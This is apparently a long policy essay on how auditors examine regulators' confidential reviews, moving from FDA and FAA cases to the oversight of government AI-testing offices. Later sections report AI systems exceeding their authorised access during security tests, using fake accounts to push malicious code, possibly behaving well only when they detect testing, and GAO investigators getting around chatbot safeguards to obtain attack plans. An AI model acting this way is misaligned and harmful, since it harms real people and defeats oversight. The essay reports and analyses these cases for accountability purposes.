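On November 17, a few hours before GAO published its recommendation, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would post its reviews, according to Inside Health Policy. The department had already seen and answered the recommendation, so the timing was probably no coincidence. But the recommendation may not have been the only cause, because BioCentury's *FDA to post data on COVID-19 therapeutic, vaccine EUAs* (2020) also attributed the decision to public criticism of some of the authorisations.

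The FDA then released summaries of its reviews for two new treatments and one earlier treatment, along with detailed memos on the first two vaccines. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the FDA had by then released a summary for only one of the four earlier authorisations.

GAO asked the FDA to publish its reviews because it thought seeing the evidence would help people trust the decisions. It could instead have read the reviews itself and told the public whether the FDA had followed its rules. The FDA gave much the same reason for publishing when it posted the documents. Publication was also fairly easy, since the FDA already had a way of removing trade secrets from its reviews of approved drugs.

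### How long did the reports take?

GAO gave its advice on emergency authorisations the month before the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, in time to affect those decisions. The main reports on individual decisions took much longer.

| Decision | Date | Report | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell Plan B over the counter | May 2004 | GAO | November 2005 | 18 months |
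| Approval of Aduhelm | June 2021 | House committees | December 2022 | 18 months |
| Approval of Aduhelm | June 2021 | Health department's inspector general | January 2025 | 43 months |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | March 2017 | Transportation Department's inspector general, timeline | June 2020 | 39 months |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | March 2017 | House transportation committee | September 2020 | 42 months |
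| Certification of the 737 MAX | March 2017 | Transportation Department's inspector general, full audit | February 2021 | 47 months |
| EMA's conclusion on HPV vaccines | November 2015 | European Ombudsman | October 2017 | 23 months |

These delays have different causes. The second MAX crash, which prompted the inspector general's work, came two years after the plane was certified, and the full audit took almost two more years. With the HPV vaccines, nearly half the delay came before anyone complained to the Ombudsman. The health department's inspector general announced a review two months after the Aduhelm approval, but took another 41 months to examine 24 drugs and write the report.

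A late report can still help with future decisions, but it does little for people affected by the decision it examines. Biogen had stopped selling Aduhelm by January 2025. The Plan B report was more timely because it came out while the FDA was still considering a revised application.

GAO could report quickly on emergency authorisations because Congress had already ordered it, in a pandemic relief law, to monitor the government's response, so it did not have to wait for a scandal or a request. It was also reviewing a policy across several products, which takes less time than reconstructing one disputed decision.

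### Unanswered letters to the FAA

Reports also take longer when the agency is slow to supply evidence. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had trouble getting answers from the FAA in 2019 and 2020, even though the administration was also Republican. He sent seven letters containing 30 specific requests. After 20 months, more than half of the requests were still unanswered or only partly answered, according to the committee. The Transportation Department's lawyers, who handled all of the requests, would not say which documents answered which request or whether any answer was complete.

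On July 31, 2019, Wicker requested every communication between FAA staff and Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had asked for MCAS to be removed from the training board's evaluation. Wicker's staff marked this request as a priority in September. On October 7 the department supplied a small set of routine emails.

On October 18 news organisations reported on messages in which the pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS. The FAA's congressional liaison office sent those messages to four committees the same day. Five hours later it released some of the emails the pilot had sent to FAA staff, including one from March 2016 that asked the agency to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The department's lawyers later sent their own answer to Wicker's request, without the emails that the liaison office had just released.

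The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that this suggested the lawyers had withheld the emails intentionally. That inference is stronger for the emails than for the messages, because FAA staff had received the emails and the agency could have searched for them in July. Boeing had given the messages to the department only a day earlier, although the company had found them months before. Different searches by two offices could also have produced the same result. A jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud.

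The committee had similar difficulties with witnesses. It asked to interview 21 FAA employees, and its own figures for how many it interviewed range from nine to 11. Three others left the agency before they could be interviewed. One employee answered questions about the disputed simulator test, in which Boeing had allegedly coached the pilots. When staff asked another employee about the same test a few weeks later, a department lawyer would not let the employee answer because the FAA was still deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

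FAA head Stephen Dickson told a Senate hearing in June 2020 that it was "inaccurate" to accuse the agency of failing to cooperate. According to Roll Call, he said it had responded on seven major subjects and would redouble its efforts. The committee had interviewed only four employees in the six months before the hearing. It interviewed a fifth two days later and two more in July, so the public hearing seems to have achieved more than the letters had.

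### Did FAA leaders obstruct the inspector general?

The Senate committee's most serious allegation was that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the inspector general's review of the crashes. The evidence it gave was one manager's account.

Brian Rochester, who ran a division of the FAA's training academy in Oklahoma City, had long criticised the agency's training, and his superiors knew it. On April 1, 2019, he accepted an invitation to take part in the inspector general's review. Later that day, a director in the FAA's certification service told him that the review did not need his input. Rochester believed the agency wanted to protect itself from his criticism.

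He may have been right, but the director could also have thought a training manager had little to add to a review of how the FAA certified an aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee did not settle the question and referred the allegation to the inspector general. It was justified in writing "may have", but people who read only the summary would not learn how little evidence there was.

If Rochester's account is right, it shows that an agency can leave its critics out of an inspector general's interviews without refusing any request, by not recommending them as witnesses. A legal right to "all records" does not prevent this. An inspector general can interview an employee without the agency's approval, but first has to know that the employee has something to say.

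In a statement quoted in WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*, the FAA denied the committee's allegations generally but did not address this one separately.

### The Commission's missing vaccine records

The European Court of Auditors met a more direct refusal when it audited the European Commission's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines. The audit did not cover the EMA's scientific review, but it tested the Court's right to any document it needs for its work.

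By the end of 2021 the Commission had signed vaccine contracts worth about €71 billion. A team of Commission officials and national representatives normally held preliminary talks with each manufacturer before the formal tender. But in March 2021 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, held these talks with Pfizer and BioNTech herself. The resulting contract was the largest, for 900 million doses with an option on 900 million more. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) noted that leaving the negotiating team out of these talks went against the Commission's own decision on how to buy vaccines.

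The auditors asked when the preliminary talks had taken place, which scientists had advised the Commission, what terms the two sides had agreed, and what records existed. They reported that "none was forthcoming". This was a serious gap because companies and negotiators settled the price, volume and liability terms in those talks. For the first nine contracts, the auditors found that the formal tender had added nothing to the main points the two sides had already agreed.

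The European Court of Auditors had access to the other relevant Commission documents, including minutes and emails, and could assess most of the programme. But it could not report how the EU had reached the terms of its biggest vaccine contract, or whether the Commission had kept any record of the talks.

The Court of Auditors put pressure on the Commission by publishing the fact that it had been refused information. It also had the option of going to the EU's Court of Justice, but the court challenge came from a journalist and the *New York Times*, over text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive. In January 2022 the European Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission had handled a request for those messages, but the Commission still did not release any. The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal in May 2025.

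### The dismissal of the inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those for health and transportation. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". He dismissed the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

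The law lets a president remove an inspector general, but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a substantive reason for each dismissal. Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued, including Christi Grimm of the health department. Eric Soskin, the transportation inspector general, instead filed a brief supporting the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*.

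Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, calling the violation "obvious," CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, because the President could give Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. She put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a related dispute about the President's power to dismiss officials. The case had resumed by July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

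An inspector general therefore has strong rights to see files but little protection against being removed. The notice period gives members of Congress time to object, but their objections alone cannot stop a removal.

The offices have kept working. The transportation office's audits of the MAX's engine fumes and of aircraft manufacturers both date from 2026. According to Halleman (2026), *HHS watchdog says it’s targeting Medicaid, Medicare Advantage fraud*, the health office was concentrating on fraud in those two large health insurance programmes. Between October and March it had barred more than 1,200 people and organisations from federal programmes. Health insurance fraud was a large part of its work long before the dismissals, so this focus does not prove that it has lost interest in the FDA.

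Any effect on independence would be hard to detect, because an inspector general who fears dismissal could choose safer subjects, and the public would never learn about the audits the office decided not to start.

### Who will run GAO?

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has much more protection. The term lasts 15 years, and only Congress can end it early. Choosing a new Comptroller General therefore matters more than most appointments, and in late 2026 Congress was doing it in a hurry.

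The law calls for a bipartisan panel from Congress to recommend at least three candidates to the President. The panel's previous search took more than a year. Heckman (2026) reported in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* that this time the panel had 24 hours to find candidates, and that leading Democrats called the process a "sham". The next day, Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the process had collapsed.

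On November 16 Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office, as Heckman (2026), in *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*, reported. GAO had challenged several of the administration's decisions on spending and staffing. Ueland told senators that he was "not here as a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*

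The appointment could affect GAO's access to files, because the Comptroller General decides whether to threaten a lawsuit over withheld records, and the director of Ueland's current office can block some of those lawsuits.

A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination on December 1. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, refused to let his colleagues approve it in a group of nominees, so Ueland would need a separate vote (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). The Senate was preparing to hold that vote before the end of the year.

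## Who reviews AI models in confidence, and who could audit them?

The United States, Britain and the EU each have a government office that examines advanced AI models and keeps much of what it learns confidential. Audit bodies have jurisdiction over all three, but as of early December 2026, none of those audit bodies appears to have published an examination of a confidential model evaluation.

An auditor of the American and British AI testing offices would have less law to rely on than an auditor of the FDA or the FAA. Companies need approval from those two agencies before they can sell a product, whereas AI developers let the testing offices test their models voluntarily and can decide how much to share.

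### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and research agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that month CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

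CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions to learn what a model could do if somebody got past its safeguards, but the results may include instructions that nobody should publish.

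The public learned less about this work as 2026 went on. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. The sharing is voluntary, and national security agencies will design the framework for evaluating the risks, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

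A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on June 30 and asked them to let CAISI publish (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that more published research would help American developers and the people who design tests for models, and he pointed out that CAISI had played a leading part in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. His case rested largely on competition with China, and he said little about accountability.

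In November, CAISI was still not publishing and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

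The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and CyberScoop reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head. An auditor trying to find out who approved a particular evaluation might have to question all three.

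### CAISI's part in the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The administration intervened in the release of several models in 2026, with little involvement from CAISI. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

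Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people with access to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic after the government first responded to Mythos. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

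If this account is right, CAISI's file on the model would contain the test results but probably not the reasons for the decision. The FDA's file on Exondys 51 contained both the manager's reasons and the reviewers' objections. For Mythos, the Commerce inspector general could read CAISI's results and the papers of the department's export control officials, and the Treasury's inspector general could ask for Bessent's papers. No inspector general covers the White House, and GAO sued unsuccessfully for records from Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

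Informal reporting to the White House would make this worse. Unless somebody writes down a conversation with a White House aide, an auditor has nothing to read, as with the FDA's unrecorded meetings with Biogen.

### Britain's institute and the EU's office

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access or block a release. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart. ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The funding comparisons differ mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to CAISI's annual $10 million.

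AISI publishes many of its results in aggregate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and described how their abilities had changed, mostly without naming the model behind a result. AISI has occasionally published results for individual models, including a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American centre in 2024. Readers of the aggregate figures can learn that models in general are getting better at, say, finding software flaws, but not whether AISI warned a company about a particular model before release.

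Developers disclose some of the reviewers' findings themselves. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. This counts in AISI's favour but is only weak evidence against CAISI, because CAISI could have reported problems privately and the companies decide what goes into these documents.

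AISI has influence in government despite its lack of powers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An auditor might want to know whether the prime minister saw the same findings as the developers did.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give the office technical documentation on request. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act requires the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives.

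### Which auditors have jurisdiction, and have they looked?

| Office | Audit bodies and committees | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce inspector general, GAO, congressional committees | The first two can read its records; committees can demand records and publish them |
| AISI | National Audit Office, select committees of the House of Commons | The audit office has a statutory right to the department's documents but may not question the merits of policy objectives; committees can call for papers and witnesses |
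| AI Office | European Court of Auditors, European Ombudsman, European Parliament | The Court can examine how the office spends its money and manages its work; the Ombudsman can examine its conduct; Parliament can question the Commission and votes on its accounts |

The Commerce inspector general is the most obvious auditor for CAISI, with authority over "all programs and operations of the Department", according to Commerce OIG's *FY2027 OIG CJ Submission* (2026). But the office has shown little interest in CAISI. Commerce OIG's *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), published in March, includes two projects specific to NIST, one on manufacturing awards and the other on semiconductor subsidies, but none on CAISI. The office expected to add more projects during the year, but the 12 newest entries on its website in early November did not include one on CAISI either.

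Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026), its October 2026 list of the department's most serious problems, has three themes: national security and American business interests, stewardship of taxpayers' money, and reliable services. The published summary does not mention CAISI. The AI section of the previous list, Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), was about the department's own use of AI. For example, Commerce OIG criticised the patent office for having no measurable objectives for its AI tools.

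CAISI's small size may be part of the explanation. Its $10 million budget is about 0.1 percent of the roughly $11 billion the department spends each year. The inspector general's office issues about 29 audit reports a year and is supposed to concentrate on the greatest risks. Planners who measured risk by the money at stake would almost never choose to audit CAISI, although a missed danger in an AI model could cost far more than the centre's budget.

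Lack of technical knowledge is a less convincing explanation. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that the same inspector general audited NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and found that NIST had no sustainable process for managing its growing backlog. An audit of how CAISI plans and records its evaluations and passes on the results would require similar skills.

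The office has also had a leadership problem. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported to the President in September 2026 that Duane Townsend had broken the law by calling himself acting inspector general the previous December, after the legal limit on acting service had run out. By September nobody was using the title. An office in that position would find it difficult to take on, as its first project, an audit that might embarrass the White House.

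GAO has come closest to auditing a body like CAISI, though at the Pentagon rather than at Commerce. It found that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). GAO could establish this without reading any model evaluations. An auditor could check staffing in the same way at CAISI, which has lost staff while taking on agreements with three more developers.

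Auditors in Europe have also kept to more familiar subjects. In 2024, the National Audit Office reported on the British government's own use of AI, and the European Court of Auditors reported on EU investment in AI. METR, a private American evaluator, has reviewed one of Anthropic's assessments of its own models, but that was not an audit of a government's testing.

### GAO tests four chatbots

In November 2026 GAO published evidence about the safety of AI models from its own tests. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had asked for the study. That spring, GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of four of the most popular AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to find out whether the platforms would help somebody plan an attack.

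GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced, in less than 12 hours, feasible information that could help a malicious person plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards responded every time, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with well-known techniques. They then checked with experts and through their own research that the plans were viable. None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned that the platforms could assemble it within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months.

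The investigators assigned each platform at random to one of two kinds of attack and ran the test once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One run cannot show which platform is safest or how often its safeguards fail. It does suggest that failure is not rare. If such an attempt worked only half the time, the chance of four successes in a row would be:

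0.5^4 ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division told GAO that they continually test their systems, have several layers of protection against misuse, and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, and the delay between testing and publication is a weakness of the method. When GAO released its findings in November, the public could not be sure that they still described the products on sale.

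GAO left out the specific results and didn't say which platform had produced which plan, but it gave its findings to the companies on request. Readers learned that the safeguards had failed, but not how to defeat them. They also couldn't compare the four companies, so no company had to fear losing customers to a safer rival.

### Testing a product and auditing its reviewer

GAO could run these tests without anyone's permission because the chatbots were on sale to the public. Nobody could block the tests by withholding a file or claiming executive privilege. Direct testing also shows whether the safeguards work, without relying on paperwork. Auditors of the FDA mostly avoided such questions about merits.

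A member of the public who read GAO's findings could reasonably conclude that the products were unsafe, but not that CAISI's review of them had failed. CAISI may have found the same weaknesses months earlier and warned all four companies, found them and told nobody, or missed them. Those possibilities would call for very different remedies, and only somebody with access to CAISI's records could tell which is true.

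Ordinary users also cannot test a model before release or obtain a version without safeguards. The released product, with its safeguards in place, is only part of what CAISI evaluates.

The two methods would work best together. GAO could check whether CAISI's evaluations had found the weaknesses that GAO's investigators found in the same models, which would test CAISI's technical judgement without relying on the word of its staff. If a few investigators could bypass a safeguard in less than 12 hours and CAISI's specialists had recorded it as strong, the auditors would have good reason to look closely at how CAISI tests. They would need to make sure that both teams had tested the same version, because a safeguard can change within a month.

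### Which records would an auditor find?

An auditor who asked CAISI for its file on a model could expect to receive the agreement with the developer, test plans, prompts and outputs, scores, draft assessments and related correspondence. Federal law requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions, but it does not specify how many of a model's outputs a tester should save. No statute lists what an AI evaluation must contain, although the law does list what a new drug application must contain.

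An auditor probably wouldn't have access to the model that was tested. A statistician can reanalyse the data from a drug trial years later, but a developer may withdraw or change a model within months of the test. An unreleased version without safeguards may be even harder to get back. The auditor could then read what CAISI's testers wrote down but couldn't repeat their work, so complete transcripts would matter more than minutes did in the Aduhelm case.

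It is unclear whether the five agreements restrict what CAISI may share with auditors. A confidentiality promise could not by itself override the legal rights of the Commerce inspector general and GAO to see CAISI's records. But those rights would not help if an agreement required CAISI to return or delete its data after a test, or if the developer had never handed the data over. GAO would also have more trouble if the June executive order moved evaluations into intelligence agencies, because it might be unable to sue them for records.

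The Commerce inspector general can subpoena a developer's documents, but a subpoena does not authorize tests on the company's systems. GAO's subpoena power is narrower. A clause in each agreement letting auditors see the part of the record that the developer holds would solve much of this problem, and would have no downside for CAISI unless developers refused to sign.

Developers can stop working with CAISI, and might do so if they dislike its auditors. They could also fairly ask whether the government would keep their secrets safe. The Commerce Department's inspector general rated the department's information security for fiscal year 2024 at level 2 of 5 in four areas and level 3 in the fifth, below the level 4 needed to count as mature. The ratings cover the whole department, and CAISI may do better, but every additional reader of a dangerous evaluation adds some risk of a leak.

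### What happened when AT&T did not agree

The inspector general recently had this problem with a different technology. FirstNet, a small authority within the Commerce Department, oversees a national wireless network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. AT&T built the network on its own commercial infrastructure and operates it under a 25-year contract signed in 2017.

In January 2026 the inspector general's office began evaluating how well the network could detect and respond to cyberattacks. Its auditors planned to imitate the methods of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-aligned hacking group, as they had on other important systems in the department. They could not reach an agreement with AT&T to test the live network or even review third-party security tests. In April they changed the evaluation to cover FirstNet's own oversight of cybersecurity, according to Commerce OIG's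 *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026).

So the auditors, who had planned to test whether the network was secure, instead examined how an agency supervised it. The inspector general explained that a document review looks at each protection separately and may not show how they work together in a real attack, while hands-on testing finds weaknesses that would otherwise go unnoticed. FirstNet could not make up for the missing tests, because it does no hands-on testing either and relies on AT&T's tests, monitoring data and reports.

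AT&T may have had good reasons to keep auditors from simulating an attack on a network that emergency services use every day. An AI model is easier to test safely, since the developer can provide a separate copy. But the inspector general could not run the test even though AT&T was a government contractor with $6.5 billion at stake. AI developers work with CAISI only under voluntary agreements, so an auditor may have less leverage over them.

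Commerce OIG attributed the difficulty partly to Congress, which in 2012 told FirstNet to use existing infrastructure as far as was economical. Congress has not yet made an equivalent choice about AI testing, so it could still require by law that auditors have access before the arrangements become difficult to change.

### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

CAISI's duties include managing the agreements with developers, testing American and foreign models and coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, so an administration can easily sideline CAISI, and anyone would find it hard to audit. GAO and the inspectors general could compare what the FDA and FAA did with what the rules required. But an auditor who found that CAISI had tested a model for two days, or had told the White House but not the developer about a danger, would have no statutory standard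 to judge it by.

A House committee took up one remedy, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in the last week of June 2026. The bill would put CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, according to Transformer. It would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority.

A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft, which would make CAISI a separate part of the Commerce Department and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing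 in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

Under the larger bill, CAISI would supervise private auditors as well as test models, much as the FAA supervises Boeing's delegates. The inspector general could then examine whether CAISI had licensed competent auditors and acted on their warnings. But private organizations would hold much of the evidence, as Boeing did, so the bill would need to give public auditors the right to see the private auditors' files.

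## Could full-access audits replace public disclosure of AI evaluations?

Auditors with full access would make it much safer to keep the dangerous parts of an AI evaluation secret, but they could not replace publication of the rest. They could establish whether a government testing office such as CAISI or AISI did its job. But specialists still disagree about how to measure how dangerous a model is, so readers need the evidence as well as the conclusion.

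The case for relying on auditors depends on six claims:

1. Some details of an evaluation would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish.
2. An independent body can read all of them.
3. That body can recognise a bad review.
4. It can report its verdict without revealing the details.
5. The public has good reason to believe the verdict.
6. Somebody with power acts on it.

Full-access audits could replace public disclosure only if auditors can recognise mistakes and someone acts on their findings. An auditor who reads everything but cannot recognise a mistake gives false reassurance, and even an excellent audit does not improve the next evaluation if nobody acts on it.

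### How much has to stay secret?

Nobody should publish the exact prompts that made a model help with a biological weapon. Test questions need some protection too, because a developer could train its next model on published ones, even by accident, and the model's score would then reflect memory instead of ability.

Commercial secrets are harder to assess. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share all its safety information, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The second category can cover a great deal. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,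 saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason has some merit, since developers in a closer race may spend less time on safety. But it could justify withholding almost anything a leading developer knows, so someone else should decide how far it extends. An auditor could test redactions to AI evaluations as the European Ombudsman tested those in the Humira reports. METR (2025) did something similar in a pilot, when it received redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's redactions.

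A testing office could safely publish much of the remaining file, including which version of a model it tested, for how long, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, and whether the office warned the developer of a problem. An office can even publish its own failures, as AISI did in August 2026 when it reported on a test in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by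 default in such tests.

### Can one body read everything?

American law already gives inspectors general and GAO wide rights to see a testing office's records, but an AI evaluation may produce too many records for anyone to read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing set only in August, while assembling material to share with METR.

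Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other incident as serious. No auditor could read 9.2 million transcripts, so an auditor would mostly be checking the search itself. The auditor would need to know what the search covered and how often it missed incidents already found by other means. Repeating part of the search with another developer's model would also make sense, since Anthropic had used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. The fourth incident still supports outside audits, because staff found it while preparing for one.

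An auditor's access is also more secure if the law guarantees it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. The company has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise.

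Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about revocable authority, since a bank cannot send its examiners away. A public auditor with a statutory right to CAISI's files would be in a stronger position, although the President can dismiss inspectors general, and developers can leave CAISI's voluntary programme.

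Secrets could also leak from the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody saw sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

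### Can auditors recognise a bad review?

Skilled reviewers have found mistakes in AI risk assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument along with some unpublished material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". A careful auditor without knowledge of AI could have found that error. METR also objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, which takes some knowledge of survey methods to recognize. Its most important criticism, which required knowledge of AI, was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that models might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before they could do all of it.

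METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, but still agreed that it was, based on METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation. An auditor who examined only the quality of Anthropic's evidence would have stopped at the first conclusion, leaving readers unsure whether to worry.

Auditors will find other claims much harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that anyone can yet "verify" most of what developers say about losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor of the FDA can at least compare one drug trial with thousands of others, but an auditor of CAISI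 would often have to decide what a good evaluation looks like before judging whether CAISI had done one.

EconoTimes reports a practical example from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, known as a harness, and a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. A review that tested only the model could badly underestimate what the agent can do. An auditor who did not know about harnesses would not notice the problem, even if every document in the file were accurate and complete.

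Even the experts who know the evidence best sometimes disagree. According to XenoSpectrum, both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might explain it, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested, in which case the good behaviour could disappear in ordinary use. An auditor with full access would probably face the same uncertainty, and should report it instead of choosing one explanation.

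### How many flawed reviews would an audit miss?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Suppose that four out of 40 were seriously flawed and that auditors picked ten at random. They would miss all four if every flawed review happened to be among the 30 they did not read. The chance is 30/40 for the first flawed review, 29/39 for the second once the first has escaped, and so on:

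(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30, or 30 percent

If the auditors read 20 reviews, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But this assumes that they recognise every serious flaw they read. Suppose they recognise only half. With 20 reviews, the chances of reading none, one, two, three or all four of the flawed ones are about 5, 25, 40, 25 and 5 percent. Each flawed review they read halves the chance of finding nothing, so the overall chance of finding nothing is:

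0.053 + 0.249/2 + 0.395/4 + 0.249/8 + 0.053/16 ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent

| Reviews read, out of 40 | Chance of finding none of the four flawed reviews if auditors recognise every flaw | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 58% |
| 20 | 5% | 31% |
| 40 | 0% | 6% |

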